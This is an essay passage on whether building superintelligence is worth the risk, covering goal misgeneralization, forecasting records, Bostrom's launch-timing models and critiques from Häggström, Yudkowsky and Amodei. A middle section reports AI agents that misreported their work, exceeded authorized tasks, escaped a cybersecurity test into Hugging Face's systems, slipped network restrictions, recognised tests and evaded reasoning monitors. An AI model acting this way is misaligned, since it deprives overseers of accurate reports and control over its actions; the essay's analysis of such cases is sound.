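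There is some evidence that training works. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls alignment, or getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, the "primary lever" for preventing bad behaviour. In simulations of more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's programming agent, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI ran this test itself, but a fall of that size would be surprising if training had no effect on models' goals.

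But developers can only reward behaviour, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with a simple video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They rewarded a program for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the far end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, and nothing in its training had distinguished that goal from reaching the coin.

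A model that people reward for helping the poor might learn to do that, or it might learn to write reports that please their readers. Both kinds of model would do equally well in training as long as the readers could tell good reports from bad. In the chess calculation, training raises p, the probability that the machine is playing for the right side. Nobody yet knows how to measure p for a machine whose work is too advanced for people to check.

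### How well people have predicted AI so far

If people cannot predict today's AI systems, they have little reason to trust their predictions about a superintelligence. Their record so far is mixed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put questions about AI to specialists and to "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across this question and three others about test scores, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the specialists gave them 24.6 per cent.

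These forecasts were far off, and knowing about AI improved them, but not enough to make them accurate. However, all four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

People who expected very fast progress have made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an approaching intelligence explosion. Early in 2026 the project checked its predictions and found that measurable progress during 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described. Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of all code within three to six months. Fourteen months later his own company claimed that AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

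Broad trends have been easier to predict than particular achievements. Someone who extended a straight line through Epoch AI's index of capabilities in September 2024 would have been roughly right two years later, without knowing which mathematics problems the next model would solve. Israeli and Goldenfeld found the same kind of large-scale regularity in their computer models. But all these forecasts were about ability, and they cannot show what a machine will use its ability for.

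### Models that went beyond their instructions

Developers have had more trouble predicting how far their models will stay within limits. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, in some internal tests the model had not accurately disclosed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

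The model had also become better at its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", stopping before a task is complete. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. Anyone who wants machines to end poverty will face the same difficulty on a larger scale. A machine would achieve very little if it gave up whenever a ministry failed to answer, but if it also worked around the ministry's refusals, it would be governing the country.

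GPT-6.1 Astra was one of several such cases. According to Digital Trends, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test earlier in 2026 while trying to complete their assignment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After another agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. It resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

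The chess example fits these cases rather well. The developers knew what task they had set, and the agents did pursue it, but the developers failed to predict the means. That hardly matters in chess, where every legal move is acceptable, but it matters a great deal in a policy for feeding a country, because people care about the means almost as much as the result.

Engadget reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* that OpenAI said it would keep the same underlying model, look for the cause of the problems and train the model further, using rewards to encourage the right behaviour. In November the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known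 obstacles when reporting on its work.

So the retraining seems to have repaired much of the damage in about two months, which supports the view that developers can shape goals. But according to the same safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will make it look more obedient than it is in ordinary use. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, which is possible but can't be established from the scores alone.

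None of these models is a superintelligence, and their misbehaviour is weak evidence of how one would behave. The tests often put models in situations meant to provoke failure, and the developers found the problems, mostly by comparing what a model had done with what it reported. That comparison will become harder as machines do work that fewer people understand. The cases are still evidence against the assumption that a more capable model will automatically behave better, since GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but kept to its limits less well. However, one model from one company does not establish a trend towards worse behaviour.

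A better record of predictions would help. Before testing each new model, developers could ask outsiders to forecast how often it will exceed its permissions on a fixed set of realistic tasks, then publish the forecasts beside the results. If the forecasts stayed accurate through several large gains in ability, people would have some reason to trust similar forecasts about more powerful machines. OpenAI had scheduled GPT-6.1 Astra for release in October, so even a few weeks before then, the people who knew the model best presumably did not foresee its failure.

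## Whether the hope justifies the risk

If developers can't be sure what a superintelligence would want, building one puts everybody at risk, including the poor and sick people it is supposed to help. Someone can accept this and still think the attempt worthwhile, because people die every day of things that a superintelligence might prevent. Bostrom made the best-known case for caution in 2003, and in 2026 he made a detailed case for accepting a good deal of risk.

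### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated what humanity loses by delaying the settlement of other stars. He supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each. That makes room for 10²³ people at a time. If each of them lived for a century, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

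Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because a delay wastes only a little of the time available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the stars last a billion years, a delay of *d* years loses *d* / 1,000,000,000 of the possible value, and cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 1/100 of it. The loss equals the gain when *d* is 10 million. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom put the acceptable delay for that reduction at over 10 million years.

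The result holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity stayed on Earth and lasted another million years, cutting the risk by one percentage point would still justify a delay of 10,000 years. But the result depends on the view that something is lost when a person who could have existed never does, and many philosophers reject that view. It also does not support a delay that leaves the risk unchanged, or a permanent ban, which might also waste most of the future.

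In the same paper, Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist now or will exist anyway count. On that view, he wrote, extinction would take about forty years from each of six billion lives, a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty, hunger and disease. If some people now alive might live to see a singularity, anyone who holds this view must also weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the singularity arrives.

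### The patient and the surgeon

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the hope against the risk. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so Bostrom does not consider a world without superintelligence a safe alternative. He counts only the interests of people now alive and leaves future generations for later work.

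His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. Let L₀ be the average number of years people have left without it, L₁ the average if it goes well, and *p* the probability that it kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

which is the same as

p < 1 − L₀ / L₁

Bostrom set L₀ at 40 years, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is about 30. For L₁ he assumed that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of such people die each year, so L₁ is 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The threshold is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

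The table also gives thresholds for smaller gains. The middle row uses Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, which would leave a 33-year-old with 117 more years.

| Average years left after success | Highest risk if life is no better | Highest risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 117 | 66 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 60 | 33 per cent | 67 per cent |

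The 97 per cent is the risk of death at which launching the machine and not launching it both give people an average of 40 more years. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, and Bostrom has said it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. Without a launch, most people get a fairly ordinary lifespan, while with one they face a 97 per cent chance of dying at once and a 3 per cent chance of living for many centuries. Hardly anyone would call those equally good. The model also leaves out the option of waiting until the machine is safer.

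### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes that option. Each year of waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk outweighs those deaths. His formula for the best date amounts to launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r measures how fast the risk falls. If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, r is 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent.

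| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 per cent | none | none | 14 years |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 3 per cent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90 per cent | 1 per cent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

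The waits are mostly short, because very fast progress soon makes the machine safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting nearly pointless. But if researchers reduce the risk by only 1 per cent a year, under the formula it is better to launch a machine that is more likely than not to kill everyone than to keep waiting.

The model also exaggerates the harm of a short wait. Its death rate of one in 40 a year would mean about 205 million deaths annually, but Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. He chose the rate to match an average of 40 remaining years of life, but most of those deaths are decades away. With the actual death rate, the 19 per cent in the table drops to about 6 or 7 per cent, and the eight-month wait becomes about ten years.

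Bostrom then discounted each year of life by 3 per cent relative to the year before, because many people care less about the distant future. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. This lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. If life after the launch would be much better, however, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner.

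People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. Bostrom pointed out that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left. Using a typical figure for this effect from health economics, he found that a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times a life of 40, instead of 35 times. But the health economics figure comes from research on lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows how people would value a life of many centuries.

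These changes partly cancel out. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is 9.4 years in the plain model and 11.3 years with discounting. Assuming that life after the launch is twice as good shortens the wait to 6.7 years, and adding diminishing value lengthens it to 8.4.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom advised developing superintelligence quickly, then pausing before putting it to general use, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argued that researchers can learn much more about a dangerous machine once they have it, because they can test the actual system under close control and use its abilities to help with the safety work.

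In Bostrom's figures, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first three or four months after the machine exists, by 25 per cent over the following year, and by 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years after that. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent, the machine is five years away, and safety work reduces the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. The best pause is about 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 per cent. If developers could skip the five years and still pause for 1.3, the risk at launch would be about 26 per cent. Skipping them is still better in the model, because so many people would die in those five years. The model again uses a death rate more than three times the real one.

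The burst of safety progress is an assumption, but a reasonable one, because engineers usually learn more from a working machine than from a theory of it. It is harder to say whether anyone would pause. Companies racing to build the machine will probably finish close together, and each will then fear that the others won't wait. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company giving up its lead to take precautions, but he admits that any lead today amounts to a few months.

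Bostrom also listed ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, work might move to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. One commenter on LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, replied that several of these are ways of failing to pause. That is true, but a government choosing a policy has to consider how likely the policy is to fail. Bostrom wrote that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

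### Consent and future people

Bostrom's disclaimer did not reassure Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about existential risk for years. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accused Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argued that Bostrom's paper would encourage people to hurry, and that Bostrom could always say he had only explored one moral view.

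Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. A heart patient agrees to the operation and risks only her own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom never mentions consent in the paper. When LessWrong commenters raised a similar point, he replied that one can analyse the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation but a weaker one of the surgery comparison, which seems persuasive partly because readers assume that the patient has agreed.

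Häggström and several commenters also complained that Bostrom ignored what living people want for those who come after them. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that people love their parents and grandparents too, which is a reason to hurry. He left the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, observed that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not defend the view as correct but thought it could be part of a more plausible one.

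It is unclear how much people care about future generations. Stefan Schubert and colleagues found in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) that most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way, but most did when told that it would prevent a long and very good future.

Even a little concern for future generations can greatly change how long it is best to wait before launching superintelligence. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong rebuilt the timing model and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait grew from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy would be about 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to 6.

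The same reader also tested the argument with an imagined offer to kill 97 per cent of humanity and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years of life each. In Bostrom's simplest model, this is as good as a gamble with a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone gets 1,400 years, yet almost everyone would find the offer monstrous. For anyone who cares about the future, the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the massacre could have children. Bostrom answered that his simplest model ignores how benefits are distributed, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a risky technology to proceed. His answer explains why people find the massacre worse, but it does not make the gamble any better.

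### Who would get the extra years

According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are comfortable. An 85-year-old American has roughly a one-in-ten chance of dying in a given year, while a ten-year-old has about a one-in-ten-thousand chance, so the older person is far more likely to die during the same delay. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore mean an earlier launch.

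The argument for taking the risk works only if the worst off receive the benefits. One commenter imagined that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest risk worth taking would be about one in 80,000 by Bostrom's formula. That case is extreme, but poor people still lack tuberculosis drugs that are cheap and decades old. A poor family could face the same risk of death from superintelligence as a billionaire and wait much longer for the treatments it makes possible.

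Bostrom also assumed that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will succeed in medicine. Suppose instead that the probability of such success is *s*, and that otherwise people live as long as they do now. Launching then raises life expectancy when

(1 − p) × (s × 1,400 + (1 − s) × 40) > 40

The highest risk worth taking is 77 per cent if *s* is 10 per cent, and 25 per cent if *s* is 1 per cent. The argument for haste holds up fairly well against doubts about the medicine, mainly because 1,400 years is such a large gain. It holds up much less well against doubts that success would bring anything like that gain. Bostrom's models also contain no outcome worse than death, but some survivors might wish they had died. A commenter pointed out that whoever controls an obedient superintelligence could hold everyone else in permanent servitude.

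Doctors might also extend life without a superintelligence. Bostrom accepted that this would justify a longer wait, and modelled a world in which mortality falls to the same low level before the launch. If the machine is ready now with a 50 per cent risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to about 15 if people discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3. But he did not estimate how likely such medicine is, as another commenter complained. The likelihood matters because such medicine could give people most of the cures without most of the risk. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

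### The case for stopping

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because those methods can't give it goals its makers would welcome. They want governments to enforce a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, through a treaty with no end date. As Bostrom notes, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first using genetic engineering to produce people clever enough to guide the world through the transition.

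Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replied that if nobody builds it, everyone alive today will die anyway. But his own model does not support an early launch on their assumptions. If the risk is 99 per cent and never falls, the best choice is never to launch. If it falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait is about 16 years. If it falls by 0.1 per cent a year, the best wait is 58 years, and the risk at launch is still 93 per cent. Discounting the future at 3 per cent lengthens that wait to 825 years. So for anyone who thinks safety research is barely advancing, the best wait depends almost entirely on how they value distant years of life.

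Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Bostrom about testing. Bostrom expects researchers to make rapid progress once they can study the finished system. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing a machine too weak to kill everyone doesn't reliably show how one that can will behave, and that if the stronger one failed, nobody would survive to learn from it. If they are right, the months after the machine is built are the most dangerous part of the project rather than the most productive. Present systems give some support to each side. OpenAI repaired much of what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra in about two months, but its successor showed more signs of recognising tests.

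### "An extra year or two"

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) repeats his hopes for medicine and mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Amodei plainly feels the harm that delay can do, which people who call for delay are often accused of not feeling.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported the two developments that had changed Dario Amodei's mind: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that slowing down to gain even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for safety work. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree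 on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek wider agreements.

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, so a two-year delay would result in at most 124 million preventable deaths. This upper limit assumes that superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths, a delay of one to two years would result in 6 to 12 million preventable deaths.

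Even the maximum of 124 million deaths would be only 1.5 per cent of the world's population. A two-year delay would therefore save more of the people now alive than it let die if it reduced the risk of superintelligence killing everyone by more than 1.5 percentage points. Counting years of life instead of lives gives nearly the same answer if the survivors could all expect to live equally long. If future generations are counted too, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay. But if the extra time brought no safety progress, or let a more reckless developer take the lead, people would die because of the delay without any reduction in the risk.

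In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is a good reason not to treat *p* as fixed. But even careful developers will leave some risk, so somebody must still decide how much to accept. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complained that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

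Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research to improve later models. By the same calculation, each wait could result in at most 2.4 million additional deaths and would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objected that the wait would achieve too little. He compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

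Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate, whereas Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A ten-year slowdown could lead to the deaths of up to 620 million people, 7.6 per cent of humanity. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent and thinks ten years of work would bring it close to zero should accept the slowdown even if they count only people alive today. Someone who starts at 5 per cent should not, unless they also care about future generations.

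### What researchers and the public expect

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but the median respondent gave a 5 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Most of those invited did not reply, and the survey dates from 2023, before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems.

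Other groups give quite different estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI specialist put it at 3 per cent. The superforecasters have predicted the pace of AI poorly, which is a reason to give their low figure less weight, though judging its danger is a different task. In September 2026, The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that a researcher had left Anthropic because he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. A month earlier, Anthropic had raised its own assessment of the risk that its models would go out of control from "very low" to "low".

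The American public is less hopeful than the experts. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 56 per cent of AI experts, but only 17 per cent of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In a 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of American adults thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such limits, so a neutral pollster might get a lower figure. Still, the result suggests that developers lack the consent Häggström asks for, at least in the United States.

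Willingness to take the risk may vary by country. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of people in China and 80 per cent in Indonesia thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Bostrom expects people with more to gain to accept more risk, which may explain the gap. But Ipsos asked about products people already use, not about whether they would accept a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies.
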